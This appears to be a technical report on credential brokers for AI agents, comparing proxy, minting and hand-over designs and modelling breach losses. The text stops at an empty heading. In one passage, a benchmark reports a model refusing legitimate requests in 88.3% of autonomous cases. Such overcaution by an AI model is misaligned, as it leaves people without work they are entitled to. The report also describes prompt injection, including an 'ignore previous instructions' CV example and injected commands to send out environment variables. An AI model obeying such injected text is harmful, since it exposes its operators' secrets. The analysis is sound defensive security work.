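# Where privilege concentrates when a central service brokers AI agents' credentials

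## What a credential broker does for AI agents

A credential broker is a service that stores long-lived passwords, keys and tokens, called master secrets, so that AI agents do not have to hold them. When an agent needs to reach another system, the broker either uses the right credential on the agent's behalf or gives the agent a derived token, which is a narrower, short-lived credential that the broker obtains with a master secret. A written policy determines which requests the broker grants.

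Several large vendors have built credential brokers for AI agents. *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, an introduction by Infisical, which makes one itself, lists versions at Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain. The brokers are meant to address the risk that an outsider could trick an agent into handing over whatever secrets it holds. A broker keeps the secrets out of the agent's reach, but it also puts them all in one place, so whoever controls the broker can access everything that any of the agents could.

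### Agents and the credentials they need

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do next and ordinary software to do it. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, divide a typical agent into a model that plans, a memory, and tools, which are functions for reading from the outside world or changing it. The model only produces text. It receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured call to one of them. The surrounding program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that security checks belong at the tool call because that is when the model's plan becomes an action in another system.

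Most of those other systems require proof of who is calling. In Infisical's example, a coding agent needs one key to reach the company that runs its language model and another to propose code changes on GitHub. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that looks after a company's servers. It reads performance figures from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens a ticket when something looks wrong and messages the engineer on call. Without a broker, that agent holds four sets of long-lived credentials.

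The simplest credential is an API key, a long string that a program sends with each request to show which account is calling. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The key generally works until somebody cancels it.

OAuth, a standard for delegated access, uses two kinds of token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she gave the printing service her password, it could do anything she can do on the site, and she could revoke its access only by changing the password. Under OAuth, she logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service an access token, a string that represents a specific scope and duration of access. The server may also issue a refresh token,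 which the printing service sends only to that server to get new access tokens.

Each service decides how long its access tokens last. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012; a companion standard with the same main title) shows a sample token that lasts 3,600 seconds. According to *Using token rotation*, by the chat service Slack, a Slack access token never expires unless the developer switches on rotation, which regularly replaces a credential with a new one and makes the old one invalid. With rotation, the token lasts 12 hours. You therefore can't tell much from a token's name about how much a thief could do with it. A Slack access token without rotation lasts as long as any API key, so a broker has to treat it as a master secret.

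Most of these credentials are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without further proof. An API key usually works the same way. A stolen copy works as well as the original, so it matters a great deal where copies end up. Sender-constrained tokens are the exception, because they work only with a private key that the rightful user holds.

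### Secrets managers and token services

Before AI agents, companies already used two kinds of service to handle credentials. A secrets manager, or vault, stores encrypted secrets and releases them to authorized callers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one called Secrets Manager. Developers can have a program fetch its password when it runs instead of writing the password into the code, and the manager can replace the password on a schedule. A token service checks an identity and issues temporary credentials. Amazon's is the Security Token Service (STS). According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, STS generates credentials on request, and AWS rejects them once they expire, after a few minutes to several hours.

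Neither a secrets manager nor a token service is enough for an agent. A secrets manager protects a secret only until it releases it to the caller, and here the caller is the agent, which is not trusted with the secret. A token service gives the agent credentials that expire sooner, but they work only at services that accept them. Slack, for example, does not accept an STS credential. A broker can build on both. Infisical recommends that a broker fetch its secrets from a central secrets manager, and the broker that Hartman proposes issues temporary AWS credentials to agents.

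### How an agent gives a secret away

The main way to trick an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model will process, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. David C explains that the model may comply because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that text marks the recruiter's words as instructions and the candidate's as data. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers can fix by strictly separating instructions from data, but he thinks there is a good chance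 that no equivalent fix will ever exist for language models.

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for someone else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and no way to keep them apart. An agent is in much the same position when it reads a stranger's email and can use its employer's credentials.

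Those credentials usually sit where the agent can read them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) lists environment variables (settings a program receives from the operating system when it starts) and local files among the usual places, and points out that an agent can then reveal any credential it can use. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports an audit of agents in a healthcare setting that found keys in shell start-up files, in workspace folders, and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. Such an agent would treat an injected instruction to list all environment variables and send them to some address like any other task.

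Secrets can also leak without an attacker. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts, and found 520 that leaked credentials. Debugging lines that print the secret to the screen accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. In an ordinary program, the leak would be fairly contained, but agent frameworks feed printed output back into the model's input, so anyone who can question the agent can then ask for the key. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace the secret further, into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Most of these are meant to retain data, so removing the secret afterwards is hard.

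More careful models may not stop agents from leaking credentials. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether agents give credentials to destinations that should not have them, and every model it tested did. Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, leaked in 31.2% of cases in the directed setting, where the agent is explicitly asked to authenticate, and in 1.8% in the autonomous setting, where it is not. But its rate of false refusals, where it turned down something legitimate, was 6.6% in the directed setting and 88.3% in the autonomous one. An agent that refuses this often is not much use. Brokers are appealing largely because it is easier to take the secret away from the agent than to make the agent protect it reliably.

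### One brokered call

Suppose an agent's model writes a call to post a message in a team's Slack channel. A broker with a proxy design adds the master secret to the agent's outgoing request. Infisical describes this sequence for its own broker, Agent Vault, and Slack's *chat.postMessage method* documents the request.

1. The agent's program builds a web request to Slack's address for posting messages and fills in the channel and the text. In the header line where the token belongs, it puts a placeholder, because it has nothing else to put there.
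2. A network setting on the agent's side sends the request to the broker instead of to Slack.
3. The broker identifies the agent and looks up the rule for this destination. A broker with a strict policy refuses anything that no rule covers.
4. The broker decrypts the real Slack token into its own memory, swaps it in for the placeholder and forwards the request.
5. Slack receives what looks like an ordinary call. It checks that the token is valid and carries permission to write messages, posts the message, and replies with a confirmation, the channel's identifier and a timestamp. If the token has expired or lacks the permission, Slack replies with an error.
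6. The broker passes the reply back to the agent.

Other brokers differ at step 4. In a minting design, the agent receives a derived token and calls the service itself. In a hand-over design, the agent receives the master secret, and the broker revokes it afterwards.

In the proxy version the token never enters the agent's memory, so the agent cannot leak it. However, the check in step 3 covers only what the rules specify. If the rule lets this agent post in any channel, and a hidden line in an email has led the agent to post the customer list, the broker will attach the token and send the list. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company that makes a broker, concede that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a permitted but destructive operation. But the attacker can no longer take the token and use it later from somewhere else.

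### What the broker has to keep

To send that one message, the broker needed a good deal more than a Slack token. A working broker keeps:

- The master secrets, and access to the key that decrypts them.
- Whatever it takes to renew expiring tokens. With rotation on, Slack asks for a refresh token together with the app's client ID and client secret, and it revokes each refresh token shortly after its first use. The broker has to save the replacement every time. A week-old backup would contain only dead ones.
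- A way to recognize each agent. Hartman proposes certificates that tie an agent to the environment it runs in.
- Rules about which agent may use which secret at which address, and in what form the service expects it. Kenney and colleagues ran into the last part during their own tests, when their broker was set up to send a key in a header to an economic-data service that wanted it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the call failed.
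- A log of requests and decisions, without which it is hard to work out what a hijacked agent did.
- A credential of its own for the secrets manager, if the secrets live in a separate one.

An intruder would want more from this list than the secrets, because someone who can edit the rules can have the broker use a secret without reading it, and someone who can pass for an agent gets that agent's access. Hartman therefore divides the broker in two. A policy decision point approves or refuses requests and cannot read any secret. A credential delivery point reads the master secrets and acts only on approvals that the policy decision point has signed. Infisical focuses more on where the broker runs. It advises against running the agent and the broker on the same machine, even in separate containers, because a single flaw in the shared operating-system kernel would undo the separation. It also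 advises keeping the broker off the public internet, where anyone could try to send requests through it.

### An example company

To illustrate the scale of the tradeoff, suppose a company has 1,000 agents and 200 master secrets, and each agent needs five of those secrets for its work.

Without a broker, the company has to place 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 copies of its secrets, so each secret is on 25 agents on average, and replacing it means updating all of them. An attacker who hijacks one agent gets five secrets and can keep using them until the company notices and replaces them. With a proxy-design broker, the agents hold no secrets, and replacing one takes a single change. An attacker who hijacks an agent can't steal any secrets, but can still send requests through the broker to the same five services. An attacker who takes over the broker can use all 200 secrets. Which arrangement is more damaging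 to the company depends on how often each kind of break-in happens and how long it lasts.

### The evidence

Evidence on those questions is uneven. Analysis of a design shows what an intruder could reach, but not how often anyone gets in. A loss model turns that into an expected cost, and its accuracy depends on the break-in rates used. Tests cover only the attacks the testers thought of. Kenney and colleagues ran 16 security checks on their own company's broker, and it passed them all, but they say 16 checks are too few to estimate how common failures are. Researchers who find a flaw prove that an attack was possible, usually without showing that anyone carried it out. Incident reports describe real attacks, but they often rely on the attacked company's own account, and nobody knows how many incidents never became public.

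## Where authority sits in three broker designs

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, turns his two-part broker into a full specification, with three ways to give agents access and a list of eleven threats. One part of the broker decides whether an agent gets access, and the other delivers the credentials. An attacker who captures the delivery part can ignore the decision part, and one who captures the decision part needs only one cooperating agent to collect credentials. Hartman therefore overstates the protection this split provides when he writes that "compromise of one does not yield the other."

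CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Hartman submitted it as an individual in March 2026, and it expires on 30 September 2026. It is not an IETF standard. Another draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), is further along. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with how programs identify themselves, has adopted it. CB4A is best read as one engineer's reasoning about a design. The severity ratings in its threat model are his judgment and are not based on probabilities.

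### Minting

Hartman recommends minting wherever the target service supports it. Suppose an agent wants to read performance figures from Amazon's cloud.

1. SPIRE, an existing system that checks which program is running on which machine, gives the agent a certificate. By default it lasts an hour.
2. The agent signs a request that names the service, the action, the scope and the time it needs, for example 60 seconds. It also gives a reason. The policy decision point must ignore the reason, since a hijacked agent could write a very persuasive one, but investigators may want it later.
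3. The policy decision point compares the request with the written policy and with the agent's past behavior. It approves low-risk requests by itself, sends moderate ones to a person, and for destructive ones requires that person to log in again with a second factor. Then it signs the decision.
4. The credential delivery point checks the signature, reads the master secret from the vault, uses it to get a derived token from Amazon's token service, and erases the master secret from its memory.
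5. The agent calls Amazon itself. It cannot renew the token, so when the token expires it has to start again.

The advantage is that the broker handles only the token, not the agent's traffic. The drawbacks are that the agent briefly holds a real credential, and that the credential can only be as narrow as the target's token service allows.

In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta (2026) thinks most companies should use a proxy first, the reverse of Hartman's order. Posta's company sells one, but part of his argument is easy to check, namely that many services can't mint the token an agent needs. Hartman lists GitHub among the services that can mint tokens and Posta lists it among those that can't, because they mean different tokens. GitHub issues short-lived tokens to an app with access to certain repositories. To get a token for acting as a particular person, the broker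 needs that person to consent in a browser, and it then has to keep the token.

Posta's gateway stores such tokens in a database, organized by user and service. He acknowledges that this creates a high-value target. A newer protocol, ID-JAG, removes the consent screen by letting an employer's login system vouch for the user, but Posta points out that something still has to store the resulting token.

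### Proxying

A proxy can't add a token to an encrypted request without decrypting it. Infisical's *Agent Vault*, the April 2026 launch post for its broker, explains that the agent's machine must trust the broker's certificate authority, a key whose signature vouches for a website's identity. To add a Slack token, for example, the broker uses that key to pose as Slack, decrypts the agent's request, swaps in the token, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real Slack. The proxy therefore has access to every request and reply in plain text, while a minting broker has access to neither.

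A hijacked agent can switch off the network setting that sends its requests to the proxy. Infisical and Hartman both say the network itself should block every other outbound route.

In the current Agent Vault, an operator writes a list of services and the credential for each, and the agent gets a session that covers one list. Infisical lets the operator set the session to expire after 30 minutes, eight hours or seven days, or never. A session that never expires is a long-lived credential, though it works only through the proxy. If somebody revokes the session, running agents lose access within 60 seconds by default.

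The broker never gives the agent the secret, but the target might. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* demonstrates the swap with Claude Code, a coding agent, and Postman Echo, a website that returns whatever it receives. The site returned the placeholder without the broker and the real credential with it. Infisical rightly presents this as evidence that the swap works, but the reply goes back to the agent, which can then read the secret. Any permitted service that repeats a request's headers in an error message would cause the same leak unless the broker filters replies.

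### Handing over the secret

Hartman calls the hand-over design the weakest and recommends it only for old services that accept nothing but long-lived keys. The broker schedules the key to be revoked when the task ends or the time runs out. If revocation fails, the agent, or whoever hijacked it, keeps a working key indefinitely.

Revocation also causes problems when it works. In the example company, an average of 25 agents share each secret, so revoking a secret after one agent's task would cut off the other 24. To avoid this, the company would need a separate key for each agent or task. To create and cancel those keys automatically, the broker would need an administrator's credential at the target service, which is more valuable to a thief than the keys it manages.

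Some newer systems also use the hand-over design. According to AWS, its hosted vault for agents, AgentCore Identity, stores access tokens, refresh tokens, API keys and the secrets that apps use to identify themselves. *GetResourceApiKey* describes a call in which a program sends the name of a stored credential and proof of its own identity, and the vault returns the API key. This is a hand-over without the scheduled revocation, which the customer would have to arrange. For OAuth services, the call in *GetResourceOauth2Token* returns a token, as in minting. The customer's access rules limit which programs can make these calls, and a careful developer can keep the result out of the text that the language model reads. But the program that runs the agent has the key, and code that the agent runs in the same environment may be able to read it.

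### What an attacker gains from each part

The table applies to a broker divided as in CB4A. An "accomplice" is any agent that the broker recognizes and the attacker controls, such as one hijacked by prompt injection.

| Part taken over | Proxy design | Minting design | Hand-over design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Permitted requests through the broker while the hijack lasts | Permitted requests, plus derived tokens that may work elsewhere until they expire | Master secrets that work anywhere until somebody revokes them |
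| Policy decision point | With an accomplice, requests to any service the broker covers | With an accomplice, derived tokens for any service the broker covers | With an accomplice, any master secret the broker hands out |
| Credential delivery point | Every master secret it can read, and all traffic through the proxy | Every master secret it can read | Every master secret it can read |
| Secret store | Encrypted data from a stolen disk; every master secret from the running store | Same | Same |
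| Signing key for approvals | Same as the policy decision point, if the attacker can reach the delivery point | Same | Same |
| Administrator console | Power to change rules, add agents and send a secret to a new address | Power to change rules and add agents, and so to get derived tokens | Power to change rules and add agents, and so to get master secrets |
| Audit log | A map of who uses what; a way to hide tracks or stop the broker | Same | Same |

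An attacker who copies a secret store's data gains less than one who controls its software. HashiCorp's *Security model* for Vault, a widely used secrets manager, treats the underlying disk or database as untrusted, so someone who intercepts the data going there gets only encrypted text. Encryption doesn't stop an attacker inside the running store, because decryption happens there.

A broker may have several signing keys besides the one for approvals. A thief with the key that signs the agents' certificates could impersonate any agent and get whatever the policy allows any of them. In a proxy, someone with the interception key and a position on the network could impersonate any website to the agents, including the one that serves their language model. Infisical says it protects this key the same way it protects the credentials.

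Hartman also sketches a future version in which target services accept tokens that the broker signs. That would remove many master secrets from the vault, but a thief with the broker's signing key could then sign tokens for every participating service without opening the vault.

In a proxy design, administrators may be able to use the console to obtain secrets they have no permission to read. Each entry in the proxy's list pairs an address with a credential. If an administrator changes the address for the GitHub token to that of their own server, the proxy will send the token there as soon as an accomplice makes a request to that server. This may fail if the product restricts which secrets can go to which addresses.

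### Does separating policy from delivery help?

According to Hartman's table of trust boundaries, an attacker who compromises the policy decision point gains "approval decisions (not credential material)". That is accurate for the component alone, but the credential delivery point acts on those approvals, so the attacker can approve an accomplice's requests and the delivery point will deliver the credentials.

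Hartman expects human approval to remain effective during such an attack, since riskier requests still need a person's consent. His specification doesn't fully guarantee this. The policy decision point assigns each request a risk level and signs the result, and the delivery point accepts that signature. Hartman wants approvers to sign their answers too, but he does not require the delivery point to check those signatures. A captured decision point could therefore label a destructive request as low-risk, letting it through without human approval. The delivery point could prevent this for a fixed list of dangerous actions by requiring the approver's signature. That would relax Hartman's rule that the delivery point must never make policy decisions, but it seems worth it.

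The separation fails more completely when an attacker controls the credential delivery point, because the code that checks for a signed approval runs there and the attacker can skip it. The vault still returns the secrets, since the delivery point is allowed to read them. The attacker doesn't need an approval, so one of the defenses Hartman lists against broker compromise, that the separation "prevents approval of arbitrary requests", doesn't help here. Only the vault's own policy on what the delivery point may read still limits the damage. If that policy allows it to read all 200 of the company's secrets, the attacker can get all 200.

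The first version of Infisical's Agent Vault kept the secret store and the broker in one program. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* (July 2026) described this as bundling two distinct things and announced a successor, a proxy that fetched secrets from the company's main secrets manager. Infisical has since deprecated the proxy in favor of the current Agent Vault, but its *Security & Architecture* describes the proxy's internals in unusual detail. The proxy used the agent's token to find out which services the agent could use. It then fetched the secrets with its own identity, which needed permission to read every secret behind every service that any of its agents used. The proxy's built-in role was broader still, granting read access to all secret values in a project.

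The rules stopped one agent from using another agent's secrets, even on a shared proxy, but they could not stop the proxy itself from using them. An intruder in the proxy would have found the active agents' secrets already in memory and could have requested the others.

Posta proposes removing the delivery point's standing right to decrypt. In his company's product, a separate component must authorize each decryption, so the component that stores the encrypted tokens cannot decrypt them with its own credentials. He concedes that the arrangement still leaves some exposure. An intruder would still see any tokens whose decryption was authorized during the break-in, but could no longer decrypt the whole store at will.

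Even Hartman's weaker separation makes recovery easier. If an attacker controlled only the policy decision point of a minting broker, the company can shut the attacker out, wait a few minutes for the derived tokens to expire, and then deal with whatever the attacker did with them. If the attacker broke into the delivery point, the company has to assume that all 200 master secrets were stolen and replace them.

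### How long a secret stays in memory

Hartman requires the delivery point to erase each master secret immediately after minting, and says the minting design cannot avoid the brief exposure before then. Infisical's July proxy instead cached secrets for speed, refreshed them every 60 seconds and dropped them after an agent had been idle for about 10 minutes.

Erasing secrets quickly protects against someone who gets a single snapshot of the memory, such as a crash report, but much less against an intruder who keeps watching it. Suppose all 1,000 agents in the example company work continuously, each needs tokens for five services, and tokens last 60 seconds. The delivery point then mints 5,000 tokens a minute and reads each master secret about 25 times a minute. If minting takes 0.2 seconds, about 17 decrypted copies are in memory at any moment (5,000 ÷ 60 × 0.2). An intruder who only watched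 would see practically every secret within about a minute.

With one-hour tokens the average falls to about 0.3 copies, but anyone who steals a token from an agent can use it for up to an hour. Shorter tokens reduce the risk at the agent and slightly raise it at the broker. Token lifetime hardly matters to an intruder who controls the delivery point, because they can request secrets from the vault without waiting for an agent to need them.

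### Tokens that work only with a key

Hartman addresses the theft of derived tokens by making them sender-constrained with a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The agent creates a key pair and gives the public key to the delivery point, which ties the token to that key. The agent then signs each request with the private key, and the target service checks both the token and the signature.

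Hartman acknowledges that an attacker who can read the agent's memory may be able to take the key along with the token. An attacker who only controls what the agent does needs neither, since the agent will sign the harmful request itself. DPoP also offers no protection if an attacker captures the delivery point, because they can then tie a new token to a key they choose.

Posta makes the more practical objection that the token is an ordinary bearer token unless the server that issues it ties it to the key and the service that receives it checks the signature on every request. According to Posta, GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and the overwhelming majority of tokens for online business software come without this check.

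For services that don't check signatures, Hartman has a fallback in which the agent sends its signed request to a proxy, which checks the signature and then adds the real credential. If Posta is right about how few services check signatures, most traffic will go through this fallback, and a company that follows Hartman's rules strictly will mainly be running a proxy. Following the rules loosely may give a company less protection than it expects, because Hartman says brokers must use DPoP but leaves it out of the minimum version of CB4A and introduces it only in the second of three levels.

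### Outage and compromise

Hartman's comparison of the designs describes the proxy, but not minting, as a single point of failure. Of the eleven threats in his threat model, he rates only compromise of the broker as critical. These judgments are compatible because a single point of failure concerns outages, which stop agents from working. A compromise lets someone else use the access meant for the agents, and the broker may appear to work normally throughout. Hartman's motivating case, the March 2026 attack on the AI gateway LiteLLM, was a compromise.

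Even in an outage, minting's claimed advantage over a proxy is brief. Agents stop at once if a proxy goes down, whereas if a minting broker goes down they can continue until their tokens expire, which takes at most a minute with 60-second tokens.

CB4A deliberately fails closed, which makes outages more likely. The broker issues no credentials if the policy decision point, the delivery point, the vault or the audit log is down. If each of these works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are up 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time. That is about 35 hours of downtime a year, compared with about 9 for one component. Failing closed also lets an attacker who can only disable the audit log stop every agent in the company.

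Issuing credentials without a log would be worse than stopping, because it would give an attacker a reason to break the log first. Hartman does let some work continue during other outages. Low-risk requests continue if the human approval service is down, and agents can use certificates they already have if the identity system is down. In an emergency, two people together can bypass the policy decision point, for 30 minutes by default, while the log keeps running. He worries that staff under pressure will build undocumented bypasses, and rates that threat high. The obvious bypass is to put the master secrets back on the agents.

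Companies usually deal with outages by running several copies of a service. Infisical described running its July proxy this way, with the copies behind a load balancer, which distributes traffic among them, and all using the same machine identity. If one copy failed, another took over. But each copy could read the same secrets, so adding copies gave attackers more places to break in.

### When a provider runs the broker

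Hartman also describes a hosted version of CB4A. The customer runs only the software that identifies its agents, and a provider operates the policy decision point, the delivery point, the vault and the audit log. The provider becomes "the trust anchor for credential storage", so the customer's security depends on the provider's. The boundaries between the components may still exist, but they all lie inside one company, whose administrators may be able to cross them. The provider also has to isolate its customers from one another, since a flaw that let one customer into another's vault could expose many companies at once.

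AWS gives customers some control over its hosted vault. By default, AWS encrypts the vault's contents with a key that it owns and the customer can't see, according to its *Data encryption*. Customers can choose their own key instead, and then decide who may use it and when to replace or delete it. Since June 2026, they have also been able to keep the underlying secrets in their own AWS Secrets Manager (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now allows you to bring your own secrets*, 2026).

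These options let the customer cut the vault off. The customer must still trust AWS while the vault is running, because the service has to decrypt an API key to return it, and AWS also operates Secrets Manager.

Where authority sits also depends on the customer's settings. An agent often acts for a particular person, whom the calling program can identify to AWS with either a signed token from the company's login system or a plain user ID. AWS checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry, but it does not check the user ID against a login. Instead, it relies on the calling program to give the right ID and on the customer's access rules to limit who can make the call. A hijacked program with that permission could give someone else's ID and request that person's tokens. AWS advises customers to block the unverified call in production wherever signed tokens are available.

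## A loss model for one broker, many holders and divided brokers

Simple arithmetic shows when a company is safer with a broker than without one. The break-in rates below are assumptions chosen to keep the numbers round.

### One broker or 1,000 holders

Suppose a company has N agents and M master secrets, and each agent needs k of the secrets. Each year, an attacker hijacks any given agent with probability p and breaks into the broker with probability q. If agents hold their own secrets, a hijacked agent loses all k of them, so attackers steal N × p × k copies in an average year. If a proxy-design broker holds the secrets, attackers steal q × M secrets in an average year.

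The example company has 1,000 agents (N) that each need 5 secrets (k), drawn from 200 distinct secrets (M). If each agent and the broker have a 1% chance of being broken into each year (p = q = 1%), attackers steal an average of 1,000 × 0.01 × 5 = 50 copies a year without a broker and 0.01 × 200 = 2 with one. Expected theft is the same in both arrangements if q rises to 25%. Without a broker, an average of 25 agents hold each secret, so the broker reduces expected theft as long as it is less than 25 times as likely to be broken into as a single agent.

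The figure of 50 counts a secret twice if two hijacked agents held it. A secret stays safe only if none of its 25 holders is hijacked, which has a probability of 0.99²⁵ ≈ 78%. Attackers therefore get about 44 different secrets a year, and the break-even value of q falls to about 22%.

A larger fleet strengthens the case for a broker. Infisical says some teams now start hundreds of thousands of short-lived agents. If 100,000 agents shared the same 200 secrets, 2,500 agents would hold each secret, and attackers would get almost every secret every year.

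Infisical also says that with brokering the blast radius "collapses from 'every agent' to 'the broker.'" That fairly describes how many places hold secrets, but a single break-in now exposes 200 secrets instead of five. Without a broker, an attacker would have to hijack at least 40 agents, with no secrets in common, to get all 200. If hijacks are independent, the chance of 40 or more in a year is below one in a trillion. With a broker, the chance of losing all 200 secrets is 1%.

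Hijacks may not be independent, though. If all the agents run the same software, one malicious update could take over the whole fleet and expose every secret without involving a broker. The one-in-a-trillion figure applies only to attackers who hijack agents one at a time.

### Misuse through the broker

The model so far counts only stolen secrets. With a broker, attackers still hijack ten agents a year and can misuse five services through each one while its session lasts, for a total of 50 cases of misuse a year.

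Let w be the harm from one such case, as a fraction of the harm from stealing the secret outright. The company's yearly harm is 50w + 2 with a broker and 50 without one, so the broker helps if w is below 0.96. For an agent that may only post in one Slack channel, w is probably close to zero. For an agent that may delete the customer database, w is close to 1, because the attacker needs only one request. In general, the break-even value of q is 25p(1 − w). If misuse is half as harmful as theft, the break-even value is 12.5%.

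### Ten brokers and a common cause

Suppose the company splits its secrets among ten brokers with 20 each, and attackers break into each broker independently with a probability of 1% a year. The expected number of secrets stolen per year is still 10 × 0.01 × 20 = 2. The chance of at least one break-in rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%, but each break-in exposes only 20 secrets. Attackers would have to break into all ten brokers in the same year to steal all 200, which is practically impossible if the break-ins are independent.

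The ten brokers would rarely be independent of each other. A common-cause failure is one event that breaks several supposedly separate systems together, such as a malicious update to software that all ten brokers run. Suppose such an event has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, on top of the 1% for each broker. A single broker would face this risk too.

| Arrangement | Secrets stolen in an average year | Chance of any theft | Chance of losing all 200 |
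|---|---|---|---|
| No broker, independent hijacks | 50, counting repeats | Almost 100% | Below one in a trillion |
| One broker | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent brokers | 2 | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| One broker, with the common cause | 2.4 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Ten brokers, with the common cause | 2.4 | 9.7% | 0.2% |

Splitting the store still cuts the chance of total loss from 1.2% to 0.2%, but splitting it further can't lower that chance. With 200 brokers holding one secret each, it would still be 0.2%, and at least one broker would be compromised in about 87% of years. Once a company has a handful of brokers, making them less alike helps more than adding others.

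Another assumption in the model is that each of the ten brokers is as secure as the single broker. If the company spreads the same security staff over ten systems and the yearly break-in rate for each doubles to 2%, the expected number of secrets stolen in separate break-ins doubles to four.

### If losses grow faster than the number of secrets

Stealing 200 secrets could be much more than 200 times as bad as stealing one, because credentials can be more dangerous in combination. Counting secrets misses this. For example, an attacker who can both change a program and approve its release can release their own changes, which neither credential allows alone. Hartman lists a version of this problem, in which an attacker combines the narrow permissions of several hijacked agents, and rates it high.

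Suppose the cost of a break-in grows with the square of the number of secrets taken. Leaving misuse aside, the yearly cost in arbitrary units is:

- 10 × 5² = 250 without a broker, from ten separate hijacks.
- 0.01 × 200² = 400 with one broker.
- 10 × 0.01 × 20² = 40 with ten independent brokers.

The common cause adds 0.002 × 200² = 80 to the expected loss of both brokered arrangements, bringing the totals to about 480 for one broker and 120 for ten. A single broker is now worse than none, and ten brokers are much better than either. With ten brokers, two-thirds of the expected loss comes from the rare event that breaks all of them.

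The exponent need not be 2. With these rates, a single broker is worse than no broker only if the exponent exceeds about 1.87. The comparison also assumes that a different attacker carries out each hijack. If one attacker hijacked all ten agents and pooled about 45 different secrets, the loss without a broker would be around 2,000, and the single broker would again look better.

The loss from a breach can also grow more slowly than the number of secrets exposed. If most of the damage is the same however many secrets leak, for example because the company must notify its customers after any breach, ten brokers with a combined 9.6% chance of at least one breach are worse than a single broker with a 1% chance.

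### How long recovery takes

Replacing all 200 master secrets after a break-in at the delivery point takes 50 hours of work, assuming 15 minutes each. Three people could do it in 16 hours and 40 minutes, about two working days. That is 1,000 times the lifetime of a stolen 60-second token and about 17 times the lifetime of an agent's one-hour certificate.

If the team replaces the secrets in random order, the average secret stays usable for more than eight hours after the work begins. If it starts with the 20 most dangerous, it can replace those in 1 hour and 40 minutes, the same time it would take to recover one of the ten smaller brokers completely.

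These times start only when the company notices the intrusion. If the attacker still has access to the broker when replacement begins, the new secrets will be stolen too. Replacement also doesn't undo what the attacker did with the old credentials. An attacker who used an administrator's key to create another account will still have that account.

Companies without a broker have smaller but more frequent recoveries. If ten hijacks a year each expose five secrets, replacing the secrets takes 12.5 hours a year, and after each hijack the company must also update about 125 copies on its agents. With a broker, a 1% annual chance of a 50-hour recovery averages half an hour a year. That average is not much use for staffing, since the company will need either no hours or all 50.

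### Separate brokers for teams or machines

A company could put a small broker on every machine that runs an agent. Jin and colleagues designed CapSeal this way. In their tests, it added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, so speed is no obstacle to having many brokers.

In CapSeal, the same component grants and enforces permissions, and Jin and colleagues call it a high-value target. They assume the attacker does not have root access, meaning full control of the machine's operating system. They also propose running the broker in isolated hardware, which would protect it even from an attacker with root access, but their prototype does not do this.

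If the example company ran each agent on its own machine with its own broker, it would again have 5,000 copies of its secrets. But an attacker would need to take over a machine to steal the copies on it, because a hidden instruction in an email would no longer be enough. If attackers take over 0.1% of the machines in a year, they steal 1,000 × 0.001 × 5 = 5 copies. That is more than the 2 for the central broker, but losing all 200 secrets again becomes very unlikely. The company would also have to go back to updating 25 places whenever it replaces a secret.

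Giving each team its own broker avoids most of that duplication if each team's agents mostly use that team's secrets. If the company instead assigned its 200 secrets to ten brokers at random, an average agent would need access to about four brokers.

Separate brokers may still have a single owner. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer who splits users' secret keys into shares and stores them on machines at several cloud providers. The providers are independent, but the developer administers all the machines, so an attacker who steals the developer's login can collect every share. The same would be true of ten brokers that one team administers through one login system.

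Dauterman and colleagues say a good approximation of independence is to have different organizations run the parts, at different cloud providers and on different hardware. This is slow and expensive. They report that Meta, despite its resources, initially took months to bring a new advertiser into one such system.

Their cheaper alternative lets outsiders check the parts instead of guaranteeing that they are independent. Each part runs on hardware that can prove which code it is running, and a log that nobody can rewrite records every version. The log exposes unannounced changes, but it doesn't help if the published code contains a bug or a well-hidden backdoor. For very sensitive systems, they suggest developers could give up the ability to update the code. That would remove malicious updates as a shared cause of failure, but it would also make any existing flaw permanent. This seems a bad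 choice for a broker that constantly handles hostile requests.

### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

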